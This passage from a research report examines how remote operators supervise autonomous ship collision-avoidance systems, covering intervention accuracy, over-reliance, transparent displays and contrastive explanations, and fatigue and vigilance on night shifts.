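| Bad plans | Stopped, per 1,000 alerts | Missed | Good plans overridden | Break-even h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
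| 50% | 400 | 100 | 100 | None (above 100%) |
| 10% | 80 | 20 | 180 | 44% |
| 2% | 16 | 4 | 196 | 8% |
| 0.2% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 200 | 0.8% |

The same operator will find it harder to improve on a better system. When bad plans are as common as in the experiment, the operator always does more good than harm on these assumptions, but when only one plan in 500 is bad, a few harmful overrides are enough to cancel the benefit.

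When bad plans are rare, specificity matters more than sensitivity. In the 2% example, raising sensitivity from 80% to 95% moves the break-even point only from about 8% to 10%. Raising specificity from 80% to 95% moves it to 33%, because the operator then overrides just 49 good plans. Training that only teaches operators to be suspicious could therefore make matters worse, since it would probably raise sensitivity but lower specificity.

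In scenario 5, two of the five needless interventions (40%) created a close-quarters situation. That is far above the break-even point of 8%, but with only five cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%, and the scenario was unusually difficult. In easier traffic, a needless intervention may only bring forward a turn the ship was about to make anyway, and then h is close to zero.

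The assumption of equal harm is also strong. If a bad plan would cause a collision and a needless override only a near miss a tenth as serious, the break-even point rises from 8% to 82%. But the crew of another ship may compensate for a bad plan by moving out of the way. If that happened half the time, the operator's interventions would prevent half as much harm, and the break-even point would fall to about 4%.

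The calculation covers only cases in which the system raises an alert, so the table leaves out the benefit of an operator noticing, for example, a rowing boat that the software has missed. The example also does not account for how the rarity of bad plans affects the operator. If only one plan in 50 is bad, a person may check the fiftieth less carefully than the first, so sensitivity measured with four bad plans in eight could overstate the same person's sensitivity at work.

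### Relying on the system too much or too little

Over-reliance means trusting the system beyond its abilities, and under-reliance means rejecting its help when it would have done well. Over-reliance tends to produce missed interventions (false negatives), and under-reliance unnecessary ones (false positives). The errors alone are less reliable evidence of over- or under-reliance, because an operator may also miss a bad plan after misjudging the traffic or running out of time.

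The 2024 analysis suggests that participants who intervened very quickly may have mistrusted the system and that those who seldom intervened may have relied on it too heavily. The ratings that Madsen and colleagues collected give this little support, though each is a single answer from one person. If both publications number the participants in the same order, participant 1, who overrode seven plans, was the second most comfortable with relying on the system for critical decisions (68%), and participant 7, the most accurate, was the least comfortable (16%).

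Average trust was also fairly high for a system that gave poor advice half the time. Participants rated its trustworthiness at 58%, its accuracy at 60%, and their comfort with using it for critical decisions at 44%. Everyone thought such a system would be helpful, and one participant called it a good starting point even if its solution was not the best. This attitude suits a navigator who will work out the manoeuvre anyway, but it is riskier for an operator with a minute to decide, who can easily accept a plausible suggestion as the final answer.

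A later simulator experiment found more direct signs of over-reliance. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, tested displays that showed nautical students and licensed navigators more of the system's reasoning. Participants tended towards passive decision-making, going along with what was happening instead of deciding for themselves. This does not settle whether such displays improve accuracy.

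The effect of an operator's passivity depends on whether the ship waits for approval or acts unless the operator vetoes its plan. Lynch, Banks and colleagues, in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, reproduce industry guidance that calls the first level of control "directed" and the second "delegated". The participants in the fjord experiment worked with something close to the delegated level, where a passive operator lets bad plans through. At the directed level, an operator who approves everything also lets bad plans through.

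### How operators arrive at a decision

Lynch and colleagues explain decisions with the perceptual cycle model, which the psychologist Ulric Neisser developed in 1976. In this model, information from the world activates a schema, a mental template built from past experience. The schema guides the person's actions, including where they look next. Those actions produce new information, which may confirm the schema, change it or activate another, and the cycle repeats.

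For example, an operator might have seen a collision avoidance system deal correctly with a hundred crossing ferries. An alert about another ferry activates the template "routine crossing", so they look at the ferry, see that the plan passes behind it, and accept the plan. Each step is sensible given the one before, but nothing in the loop has led them to look at the fishing boats beyond the ferry. The model could also plausibly explain the two close-quarters situations in scenario 5, as participants who had already decided what the danger was may have looked mainly at the ship they were avoiding.

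In 2018, Banks, Plant and Stanton applied the same model to a fatal accident in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a trailer crossing a highway. They showed how a driver's mistaken template of what an automated system can do may lead to a fatal accident. They also held manufacturers partly responsible for helping users form an appropriate template.

Lynch and colleagues studied a case closer to a control centre, the June 2018 crash of Watchkeeper, a British military drone. It crashed during an attempted landing at West Wales Airport on a training flight. Five people were in the ground control station, including two pilots and an instructor. The researchers drew one perceptual cycle for what the operators did and another for what they should have done. After comparing the two, they stressed the importance of situation awareness, clearly defined roles, training and interface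 design.

Such an analysis is meant to explain why a decision made sense to the people who made it. It works backwards from one accident, so it cannot show how often the same conditions end well. Drones are also faster than ships and move in three dimensions. But poor decisions in remote operation are not rare. Lynch and colleagues cite a review of 68 US military drone accidents between 2011 and 2014, in which errors of judgement and decision made up about a fifth of all causal factors (53% of the unsafe acts, which were 38% of the factors).

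Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, extends this work to remote operators of ships. In a systematic literature review, Lynch identified seven factors that affect their decisions: decision support, trust, transparency, teamwork, the allocation of tasks and roles, accountability, and situation awareness. Lynch then investigated these factors with several methods, including interviews structured around the perceptual cycle. The interviews led to design and training principles that address operators' need for realistic expectations of the automation, support for their supervisory role, help with processing digital information, and ways of handling faults and recovering the ship.

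The thesis uses the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) to predict errors. The analyst breaks a job into steps, asks which types of error are credible at each one, and considers their consequences and possible remedies. Lynch applied it to an environmental survey run from a remote control centre. The method is useful before a system exists, when there are no operators to observe and no accidents to study. It identifies the steps where a decision could go wrong but doesn't measure sensitivity or specificity. The thesis complements the fjord experiment, which counts errors but has only brief interviews to explain them.

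### What counts as the right answer

Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires deciding which plans are bad. Navigation has no complete specification to settle this, so researchers rely on experts, but experts disagree. Excluding disputed scenarios is sensible, because it would be unfair to mark a participant wrong for a decision that one of three experts would have shared. However, it also removes many of the cases in which an operator's judgement matters most.

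Four officers judged recorded plans for Jose and colleagues. If they had been the expert panel, for example, the test would have kept both encounters with one ship but lost both with several ships, its only multi-obstacle encounters, because the officers split three to one on each of those. The fjord experiment did keep some multi-obstacle encounters, but probably the less contentious ones.

Excluding situations in which the experts disagree can raise operators' scores. Suppose half of all situations are clear, so that each expert gives the obvious answer 95% of the time, and half are toss-ups in which each expert is equally likely to say yes or no. Three independent experts all agree in 86% of clear situations (0.95³ + 0.05³) and 25% of toss-ups (0.5³ + 0.5³), so 77% of the situations left in the test are clear. If operators match the experts' verdict in 90% of clear situations and 50% of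 toss-ups, their accuracy is 81% in the test, compared with 70% across all the situations they would meet at sea.

In the model, experts also agree unanimously by chance on a quarter of the toss-ups, so agreement doesn't prove that a right answer exists. These cases stay in the test, which then marks half the operators wrong on them for no good reason. Using more experts would make chance agreement rarer but exclude still more of the difficult cases. Christensen and colleagues instead counted a path in their harbour scenes as acceptable if at least 60% of the raters accepted it. This keeps disputed scenes in the test and allows several right answers, though it treats a path that 59% accept as wrong.

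Experts may also know more than the operator did. The fjord study recommends giving them all relevant information and letting them replay scenarios. An expert who has seen the ferry in scenario 5 give way to the cruise ship knows how the encounter develops, which a participant with less than two minutes to decide did not. An intervention can therefore be unnecessary in hindsight but reasonable at the time. The outcome matters most for estimating risk, but a fair assessment of an operator should depend on what they could have known.

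Replacing the experts with software doesn't settle which action is right. Lighthouse (2023), a Swedish maritime research centre, simulated a collision avoidance algorithm and found that changing a few of its settings changed the ship's actions. Two developers who both tried to follow the COLREGs could therefore build systems that act differently in the same encounter, without either developer being at fault.

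*A Remote Operator's Ship Collision Avoidance Performance Evaluation Model* (2025) compares the decisions of trainee remote operators in a simulator with those of an AI collision avoidance system in equivalent situations. The trainees' decisions diverged from the system's in every time interval. The researchers see the comparison as a way to go beyond assessments based only on instructors' guidelines, and it does give trainees detailed feedback throughout an exercise instead of a single mark at the end.

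The divergence shows that people and the system steer differently, but not who steered better. A trainee might pass further away, turn earlier or change course in a way that another crew could read more easily. The trainees also chose manoeuvres themselves, while a supervisor mostly judges one that already exists. If training centres judged decisions by how closely they matched the system's, they would reward operators for agreeing with it even when they should disagree.

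## Whether displays and explanations improve supervision

The students in the fjord experiment saw each proposed route as a dotted red line, with no reasons given. A display could help an operator more by being transparent, which means showing what the system has detected, what it predicts and what it plans to do. It could also explain why the system proposes one manoeuvre rather than another. A chart that marks five detected ships and a planned turn to starboard is fairly transparent, but it doesn't show why the ship isn't slowing down instead. Researchers draw the line between transparency and explanation in different places.

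Supervisors ashore probably need more than ordinary bridge equipment. Saghafian, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain*, review a 2018 study by Man and co-authors on monitoring six cargo ships from shore. With conventional charts, radar and camera pictures, participants had poorer situation awareness, decided more slowly, were more inclined to accept what the automation offered and had trouble verifying the information they received.

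### Three layers on one screen

Researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators at work to find out what a supervisor needs to know. The dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* brings together this task analysis and the experiments that followed. The analysis produced a list of useful information but did not determine how much of it to show. Showing everything at once would probably overload the operator.

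Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore sorted the list by the system's steps: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. They present the decision first, because a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision, and then work backwards to the reasons and the raw data. Each layer keeps what the previous one showed. Their example is a radar picture in which the own ship meets another ship head-on, with several more nearby.

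1. **Decision.** The display draws the own ship's planned track for the next three steps of six minutes each. It adds "GW" for "give way" and lists the current and next actions, including speed. The operator learns that the ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard. This is already enough to question the plan, since another crew may not notice such a small turn.
2. **Analysis.** The ship on a collision course appears in red, and a second ship that matters during the avoiding turn appears in orange. Labels give the type of encounter and of vessel. A marking around the own ship shows where it can go within six minutes, and tables list details of the targets and the factors behind the choice of a safe speed.
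3. **Acquisition.** Every detected target gets a green circle and a first classification, and further tables show the state of the sensors.

Each layer can reveal a different mistake. If the system has taken a crossing ship for a head-on one, the operator can see the wrong label in the second layer. The third layer places circles on top of a radar picture, so an echo without a circle could be a vessel that the system is not tracking. A small wooden boat that returns no echo would still not appear.

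Sensor information is also hard to use. Saghafian and colleagues describe Westin and Lundberg's survey of 69 Swedish maritime pilots, who guide ships through confined waters. The survey covered a tool that predicts the ship's course. The pilots used the tool often and valued it, but many had no formal training in it, and they struggled to detect sensor errors.

The red and orange markings could save a lot of time. In the earlier time budget, finding and judging each target took 30 seconds, and an operator with six targets finished 15 seconds too late. If the display highlights two of the six and the operator checks only those, they save two minutes and finish with 1 minute 45 seconds to spare. But the operator is then trusting the system's choice of which ships matter, which is part of what they are supposed to check.

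### What 34 navigators understood

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret what a collision and grounding avoidance system was showing them in 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. The display had four levels of transparency, which varied how much it revealed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

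| | More transparency | More complex traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Better | Worse |
| Mental workload | No increase | Worse |
| Time to understand the decision and planned actions | Longer when the display showed the reasoning | Longer |

Complex traffic did harm at every level of transparency, except to comprehension (the second level of situation awareness), where transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity. Navigators who could see more of the system's reasoning understood it better, even in complex traffic.

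This is the best evidence that a transparent display helps where supervision is hardest, and it comes from professional navigators. The comprehension result is partly expected, because people who can see a system's reasoning should describe it better than people who have to guess. It is more surprising that complex traffic no longer made a difference.

Workload may have stayed stable because the extra time let people take in more information without feeling busier. An operator whose ship is closing on a tanker can't always take longer, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in applying the principle to time-critical tasks.

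The navigators had to work out what the system was doing, but an operator also has to decide whether to stop it. Better awareness should help with that decision, but the experiment didn't measure sensitivity or specificity. Its "complex" traffic also didn't include situations in which a ship has conflicting duties towards two others.

Research outside shipping has mostly found that transparency helps. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 articles from safety-critical fields. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, cite that review among those that found transparency generally helpful. They also cite a meta-analysis by Sargent and co-authors in which transparency produced a large gain in accuracy and a medium gain in speed, but also made people depend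 more on the automation.

An exception comes from three nuclear plant simulator experiments reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. In the first two, transparency helped operators when the automation controlled individual components. In the third, the automation took over whole procedures and had its own displays, and the benefit did not appear. A system that plans and carries out an avoiding manoeuvre is arguably closer to the third case.

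### How to build a contrastive explanation

Even with all three layers, the operator may not know why the system rejected a manoeuvre that looks just as good. Jose and colleagues address this with contrastive explanations, which answer the question "why this and not that?". Their planner adds up seven costs for each route, including collision risk, breaches of the rules and departures from the planned course and speed. The software builds the explanation after the planner has chosen:

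1. It takes the chosen route τ*, the one with the lowest total cost.
2. It picks two routes τ′ for comparison. One is the original route. The other is an alternative that a navigator might have expected, such as slowing down, turning to port or staying closer to the original route. Several candidates usually fit such a description, and the software takes the cheapest.
3. For each cost f, it calculates the difference f(τ*) − f(τ′). It selects the cost with the most negative difference, which is where the chosen route gains most.
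4. It translates that cost into nautical terms and inserts the result into a ready-made sentence. Collision risk becomes the distance at the closest point of approach, a breach becomes the number of the rule, and the other costs become differences in course or speed.

The software also simulates future traffic in five-second steps until the planner first departs from the original course or speed, so the operator gets the explanation before the ship begins to turn.

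In the encounter with ships A and B, without the fishing boats, suppose the planner chooses a 45-degree turn to starboard over a 30-degree turn that would stay closer to the original route. The costs below are invented and exclude any that are equal for both routes.

| Cost | 45° (chosen) | 30° (alternative) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 20 | 45 | −25 |
| Departure from the planned course | 15 | 10 | +5 |
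| Change from the previous course | 9 | 6 | +3 |
| **Total** | **44** | **61** | **−17** |

Collision risk has the most negative difference, so the operator reads that the plan passes A at 1.5 miles and the alternative at only 1.0. This explanation is short and easy to check on the chart, but it leaves out the two costs on which the alternative is better. The chosen route has the lowest total cost, so except in a tie it must be better on at least one cost, and the software can nearly always give a reason for choosing it.

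Suppose the fishing boats are back, 3 miles away on a bearing of 040 degrees, and the system has failed to detect them. The 45-degree turn takes the ship past them at about a quarter of a mile, and the 30-degree turn at about half a mile. The explanation is still correct about A, but it supports the 45-degree turn, which passes closer to the boats. A contrastive explanation can show why the planner ranks one route above another given the data it has, but an operator has to find out separately what is missing from that data.

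### What four officers made of the explanations

The four officers in Jose and colleagues' study held, or had held, management-level certificates. They judged recordings in which a map showed the plan in white, the alternative in orange and the original route in faint red, with the explanations beside the map. Afterwards, they answered six questions on a scale from 0 to 10 and discussed the system with the researchers. Each session took 30 to 45 minutes.

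The officers generally found the explanations useful for understanding the system and liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that they had enough information to accept or reject a plan. The display lacked some things a navigator would expect, such as a live camera picture and standard radar plotting tools.

The officers saw more value in explanations for encounters with several ships, and one said that explanations could even shorten reaction times in these encounters. Jose and colleagues conclude that explanations can also raise workload, but they did not measure workload directly. They inferred this from answers to a question about how explanations affect the ability to react quickly.

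In the encounter with two head-on ships, three officers rejected the plan. The fourth accepted it and said that the comparison had helped. The study did not define which decisions were correct, so the explanation may have helped this officer recognise a good plan or led the officer to accept a bad one.

Four participants are enough to uncover problems with a design. One officer objected to alternatives that reduce speed, because ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision. Three wanted to choose the alternative themselves, but the researchers had picked its type in advance for each encounter. One thought comparisons would be more useful on large ships, where each choice matters more because the ship responds slowly. The study simulated an 8-metre boat that could reach 34 knots.

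A sample of four is too small to show how common such opinions are. Even if all four officers had approved of a feature, the true share of officers who approve could plausibly be as low as 40%. The larger problem is that every officer saw explanations in every encounter. Without a comparison group, even a bigger sample could not show whether the explanations changed any decisions. Jose and colleagues also warn that novelty may account for some of the enthusiasm.

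### Too little time and too much persuasion

Reading an explanation takes time that operators may not have. Suppose it takes 20 seconds. In the earlier time budget, handling one target takes 2 minutes 5 seconds of the 4 minutes 40 seconds available, so the operator would still have 2 minutes 15 seconds to spare after reading the explanation. With six targets, they would finish 35 seconds late instead of 15. The added time therefore matters most in the encounters where officers said they wanted explanations. Reading one might still be worth the time, because a single sentence could have corrected the students in the fjord experiment who misread a plan as passing ahead of two ships.

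Another objection is that explaining a bad plan can make it more convincing. Madsen and colleagues observed passive decision-making in their later simulator experiment, which gives this objection some support. Their displays added layers of labels, diagrams and simulations, but these did not improve SAGAT scores at every level of situation awareness. Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next. Saghafian and colleagues interpret the passivity as an effect of too much transparency, which can reduce an operator's engagement.

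Pharmer and colleagues counted how often psychology students followed correct and incorrect advice in a simplified online task with one other ship. In each trial, an aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and the student had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose. Each experiment had 32 trials that required a turn. Caskade gave incorrect advice in 4 of them in the first experiment and 8 in the second.

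In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that Caskade weighed safety, efficiency and the collision rules. The researchers compared them with students in an earlier study, whose version of Caskade did not account for the rules. In the second experiment, half of the 56 students also saw Caskade's confidence in each recommendation.

The last column measures how well students told right advice from wrong. It is the percentage of right advice they followed plus the percentage of wrong advice they rejected, minus 100.

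| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, rules ignored | 66% | 85% | −19 |
| First experiment, factors explained | 72% | 68% | 4 |
| Second experiment, no confidence shown | 74.5% | 51.3% | 23 |
| Second experiment, confidence shown | 76.2% | 60.6% | 16 |

Knowing what the aid took into account seems to have helped students, who followed good advice more often and bad advice less often than in the earlier study. However, the explanation may not account for all of the improvement, because the algorithm changed along with the instructions and the article gives slightly different figures for the earlier version in different places. Even the informed students followed bad advice almost as readily as good advice.

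The confidence figures did not help. Students who saw them followed wrong advice somewhat more often, which is consistent with the objection, but the difference was not significant. The figures also contained little information, since they ranged only from 65% to 80%, while Caskade's real success rate ranged from 59% on the hardest problems to 100% on the easiest. Better-calibrated figures might help.

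In this task, "wrong" advice meant advice with a worse combined score for safety, efficiency and following the rules, so it was not always dangerous. In the second experiment, students who rejected it passed much closer to the other ship than those who followed it. The study is therefore better evidence of how people respond to advice than of how many collisions an explanation would prevent.

In the first experiment, students who trusted Caskade more tended to follow it more often, but the correlation was only 0.45, so trust accounted for about 20% of the variation in how often they followed it. An explanation that makes operators trust a system more may therefore have little effect on their decisions.

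### Explaining on demand or only in hard cases

Designers could avoid some of these drawbacks by showing explanations only when the operator asks for them. This would suit the officer who ignored the explanation in an easy encounter. Jose and colleagues suggest this approach because the officers in their study disagreed about when explanations should appear, but they have not tested it.

On-demand explanations require operators to know when to ask, so they would mostly reach operators who already have doubts. In the fjord experiment, participants' sense of understanding the system did not track their accuracy. Someone who confidently misreads a plan as passing ahead of two ships will reject it without asking for an explanation.

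Alternatively, the system could show an explanation automatically when the encounter is hard. Van de Merwe and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, because transparency protected comprehension from the effect of complex traffic. The system would then have to recognise hard encounters, and the number of ships is a poor guide. One possible signal is that the system scores its chosen route only slightly better than the best alternative of a different kind, since a navigator might reasonably prefer either. This signal would miss cases that are hard because the system has overlooked something.

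The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* proposes software that would estimate the operator's state in real time and adjust what it explains, and when. This could give a busy operator less to read, but the measures it would need are not yet reliable. For example, which brain signals rise with workload varies from one experiment to another.

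The wording of an explanation may matter as well as its timing. In Daronnat (2022), *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, explanations that described the situation had a more positive effect on participants than those that prescribed an action. On a ship, "fishing boats ahead on the new course" might do more to keep an operator thinking than "turn 30 degrees instead". Nobody appears to have tested remote operators to compare these two kinds of explanation, or to compare on-demand explanations with permanent ones.

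### What mariners think of AI advice

Mariners' attitudes affect whether they will use such a display, but do not show whether it improves decisions. For *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and alumni of the Antwerp Maritime Academy between December 2025 and April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, about half of them captains or officers of the watch.

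Respondents looked at still images, imagined being a captain called late to the bridge, and described what they saw and would do. They then saw the same images with the decision of a "maritime assistant" and scores for how much rudder and speed had influenced that decision. The first scenario was a clear encounter. The second was ambiguous, with four other vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy close by. The researchers had prepared all the advice themselves, and it was always correct.

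Respondents tended to disagree that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral on statements that expressed trust. Trust did not vary significantly with age, experience at sea, or whether the scenario was clear or ambiguous. In their comments, respondents welcomed help with situation awareness and support for young officers. They feared faulty sensor data, distraction, extra alarms and failure in a sequence of encounters, and one worried that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself".

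Most respondents said the assistant had not changed what they intended to do, but they had mostly judged the situations correctly before they saw its advice and so had little reason to change their minds. Their answers therefore do not establish that they were exercising healthy independence or that explanations have little effect. The stable trust is equally hard to interpret, because the assistant was right in both scenarios and respondents had no reason to trust it less in the second. The survey also could not test whether they would have noticed the mistakes they feared.

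## Fatigue, boredom and night work in remote supervision

The Antwerp respondents judged still images, and no ship depended on their answers. A remote operator may have to judge similar traffic at four in the morning, after several hours in which nothing has happened. People call all sorts of conditions "fatigue", and it helps to separate four of them:

- Sleepiness comes from lost sleep and from the body clock, which lowers alertness at night. AMSA, the Australian maritime safety regulator, expects night workers to be especially sleepy between 03:00 and 05:00. A sleepy operator may nod off for a few seconds and miss a target or an alert.
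- Tiredness from sustained effort follows hours of hard mental work, for example in dense traffic. To save effort, the operator may fix on the ship that looks most dangerous and neglect the others.
- Tiredness from monotony follows hours with too little to do. The Norwegian Maritime Authority lists monotony and boredom among the causes of fatigue. A bored operator's thoughts wander, so they may act late when something does happen.
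- Attention also declines during a watch, even in people who start it rested. The longer they look out for rare signals, the more they miss. An operator in this state may stop searching for what the system has overlooked and simply accept its plan.

These links between causes and mistakes are plausible but have not been measured, and one night shift can bring on all four conditions. They still need different remedies. A sleepy operator needs sleep and a bored one needs more to do, but extra work would not help an operator worn out by heavy traffic.

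Slower thinking also causes longer delays when there are many obstacles. In the earlier time budget, finding the targets, judging the plan and deciding took 40 seconds with one target and 210 seconds with six. If a tired operator needs a quarter longer for these steps, one target takes ten more seconds, which still leaves almost two and a half minutes to spare. Six targets take about 52 more seconds, so the operator finishes more than a minute late, compared with 15 seconds late when rested.

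### Four hours at the controls of a simulated ship

Direct measurements of fatigue in remote ship operators are scarce. Li, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Day-Night Conditions and Time Progression on the Fatigue*, tested six male postgraduates in navigation, averaging about 25 years old. On two different days, each took a simulated container ship out of the Chinese port of Yantian and back, once from 08:00 to 12:00 and once from 19:00 to 23:00. About every half hour they had to deal with something new, such as another ship, a beacon or a change in the weather. After every 25 minutes, they left the simulator for five minutes to rate their sleepiness and workload and take reaction tests.

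| | Morning | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness, from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep) | 2.88 | 4.72 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 35.9 | 43.9 |
| Reaction to a sound | 475 ms | 536 ms |
| Reaction when choosing between responses | 489 ms | 533 ms |

All four differences were significant, but the simplest reaction test showed none. Sleepiness rose for about an hour and a half in the morning and two hours in the evening, then levelled off. The heaviest rain and a thunderstorm came in the middle of the voyage, so the effects of time and weather are hard to separate, and this pattern may not justify a two-hour limit at the desk. Rated workload showed no trend over the four hours.

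A delay of 60 milliseconds does no harm in itself, since a ship at 12 knots covers less than half a metre in that time. Researchers use reaction time as a sign of reduced alertness, but it does not measure how much sleepiness worsens a person's judgement of a plan.

Li and colleagues' study probably understates how sleepy an operator becomes on a real night shift. The evening session ended four hours before the time when AMSA expects sleepiness to peak. The students also steered the ship themselves and got up every 25 minutes, while a supervisor mostly sits and watches. The researchers did not compare shift lengths or breaks, or test any way of checking whether an operator is fit for duty.

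### A week of watches on a simulated voyage

Project Horizon (2012), a much larger European research project, put 90 experienced deck and engineer officers through week-long simulated voyages in Sweden and Britain, during which they lived as they would on board. Some worked four hours on and eight off, totalling 64 hours in the week, while others worked six on and six off, for up to 90 hours. In some groups, the researchers also kept the officers awake through one rest period with cargo work and paperwork, as a port call might. After each watch, staff reset the simulator so that the next officer sailed the same stretch of the voyage, which let the researchers compare performance at different hours.

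Officers on the four-hour watches slept about six to seven and a half hours a day. Those on six-hour watches slept markedly less, in one period of three to four hours and another of two to three. Scalp electrodes were used to detect microsleeps, which are brief involuntary lapses into sleep. About 40% of one four-hour group had at least one microsleep on the watch from midnight to 04:00, as did about 45% of a six-hour group between midnight and 06:00.

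Microsleeps also happened during the day. In another group in Sweden working six-hour watches, about 40% had a microsleep on the 06:00 to noon watch, while nobody did on the same watch in Britain. Each group had only ten people, according to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, so a difference of four people could easily be chance.

Reactions were slowest at the end of night watches and among officers on the six-hour pattern. Yet officers carried out routine tasks with little or no loss of quality. As the week went on, they seemed to find it harder to deal with new incidents, such as a possible collision or a technical failure. Supervisors also noticed that officers passed on poorer information when they handed over the watch.

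This pattern is worrying for remote supervision, even though the evidence for it comes partly from observers' ratings. On an autonomous ship, software does most of the routine work, leaving the operator with the kind of task on which performance suffered. The sleep figures are less applicable, because a control centre does not need to copy the six-hour shift pattern. Its staff could work one shift a day and sleep seven or eight hours at a stretch.

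### Controllers who already work nights on shore

Vessel traffic operators have long worked at screens on shore around the clock. *Fatigue as a key human factor in complex sociotechnical systems* (Crestelo Moreno, Soto-López and colleagues, 2023) followed 23 of them through 32 shifts at two Spanish rescue coordination centres. The operators rated their sleepiness on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Shift | Length | Shifts studied | Before | After |
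|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 7 hours | 16 | 1.75 | 2.13 |
| Afternoon | 7 hours | 10 | 2.30 | 2.60 |
| Night | 10 hours | 6 | 1.67 | 4.00 |

The night shift was three hours longer than the others, and none of the shifts had scheduled rest periods. If sleepiness rose at a constant rate, a ten-hour morning shift would add about 0.54 points, less than a quarter of the 2.33 that the night shift added. Time of day therefore probably mattered more than shift length, although the data cover only six night shifts.

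The operators also had to silence an alarm on a phone about every 15 minutes. Their reaction times showed no significant link with fatigue, perhaps because real work often delayed their responses. Operators in Cartagena, who handled about 43 ships a day, showed no clear pattern. In Gijón, where operators handled fewer than four, all but one reacted more slowly after the shift than before it, by 0.1 to 1.5 seconds. This change was not significant, but it would fit the idea that a quiet watch reduces alertness more than a busy one.

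Results from air traffic controllers are slightly more reassuring. *Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers* (Drogoul, Delwiche and colleagues, 2026) analysed 471 three-minute tests that 17 controllers took before, during and after their shifts. Controllers had to press a button each time a signal appeared, which was every three seconds. By the end of a shift, their reactions were slower and more of them took over half a second, but they still rarely missed a signal. They reported being sleepier at night, although their average reactions were not significantly slower than by day. The researchers think the controllers gave up speed to stay accurate.

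A half-second delay in a ship supervisor's response often does no harm. But the low number of misses is weak evidence about takeovers, because responding to a signal every three seconds is very different from noticing one untracked boat during a whole night.

Drogoul and colleagues also compared the controllers with 36 young adults who had stayed awake for 20 hours. The controllers were slower even before their shifts, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of accumulated fatigue. Age may explain part of the gap, since the controllers were 42 on average and the comparison group 23.

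### Why half an hour cannot stand for a night shift

Norman Mackworth published the classic experiment on declining attention in 1950. As Arholm describes it, participants watched a clock that skipped a second at random intervals and noted every skip. Their performance fell drastically after about half an hour. An operator looking for vessels that the software has missed performs a similar task, though a traffic display offers more variety than a clock.

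In the experiment by Veitch and colleagues, monitoring for 30 minutes rather than five affected boredom but hardly affected performance, which suggests that a short dull spell does limited harm. However, 30 minutes is about the point at which Mackworth's participants began to fail, and it is much shorter than the hour and a half to two hours over which sleepiness rose in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

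A half-hour experiment covers a sixteenth of an eight-hour shift. Someone near the end of a night shift has also worked against their body clock for hours, and may have slept badly the day before. Volunteers in an experiment can expect something to happen before they go home, whereas an operator who has had 20 uneventful nights expects another. Testing the effect of a night shift would require operators to work several whole nights in a row, with few events and no hint of when they would come.

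### Losing readiness while the system works well

A sudden encounter is harder to handle after a quiet hour than during steady work. An operator who has been following moderate traffic already knows which ferry has just left harbour and where the fishing boats are, so an alert adds only one new fact. After a quiet hour, the operator may need to work out the whole traffic situation. In the six-target time budget, already knowing where the targets are would save a minute, enough to finish in time.

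Psychologists call someone in the second position "out of the loop". Arholm cites research from the 1990s and 2000s in which the more reliable automation was, the fewer of its failures people detected. Experience may not protect them. In a 1994 study by Riley, pilots relied too heavily on automation more often than students did. Arholm also describes a maritime experiment by Pazouki and co-authors with 12 participants. Among those without special training, all but one missed a failure that triggered no alarm.

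Reliable automation also gives operators less practice. Suppose an operator judges five plans per shift and 2% of plans are bad, so that a bad plan comes up about once in ten shifts. If improvements to the system cut that rate to 0.2%, the operator will see a bad plan about once in a hundred shifts, or roughly half a year of full-time work. Porathe, in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects operators who seldom intervene to lose their skills and their "ship sense", the feel for how a vessel behaves.

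In *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Frizell and Weir (2024) make a related argument about warships: automation tends to fail suddenly and in complicated situations, so the operator has to step in when least able to. Frizell and Weir would rather avoid both systems that need constant monitoring and systems that may hand over control at short notice. They rely on reasoning rather than data, and battle damage gives less warning than most encounters between merchant ships. But a crowded strait at night with a failing sensor is fairly close to the situation they describe.

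*Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships*, published by Norwegian SciTech News, describes a 2026 study in which Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik sorted written comments from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships into 12 topics. One topic was the loss of competence and awareness. One respondent complained that crews were getting lazy because they expected an alarm for everything. Aalberg was surprised that many respondents were most concerned about losing their own skills.

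These are the opinions of respondents answering as officers on ships rather than as remote operators, and nobody measured their alertness. They know how existing automation has changed work on the bridge, and their comments are a good guide to what researchers should test.

### Whether working on shore is less tiring

The strongest argument for shore work is better sleep. Noise and the ship's motion can interrupt officers' rest, according to *A Survey Exploring How Watch Officers Manage Effects of Sleep Restrictions*. Project MARTHA found that fatigue and stress increase for most crew as a voyage gets longer. A remote operator goes home after each shift. If they are ill or exhausted, a manager can call in someone else, while a ship in mid-ocean has only the people already on board.

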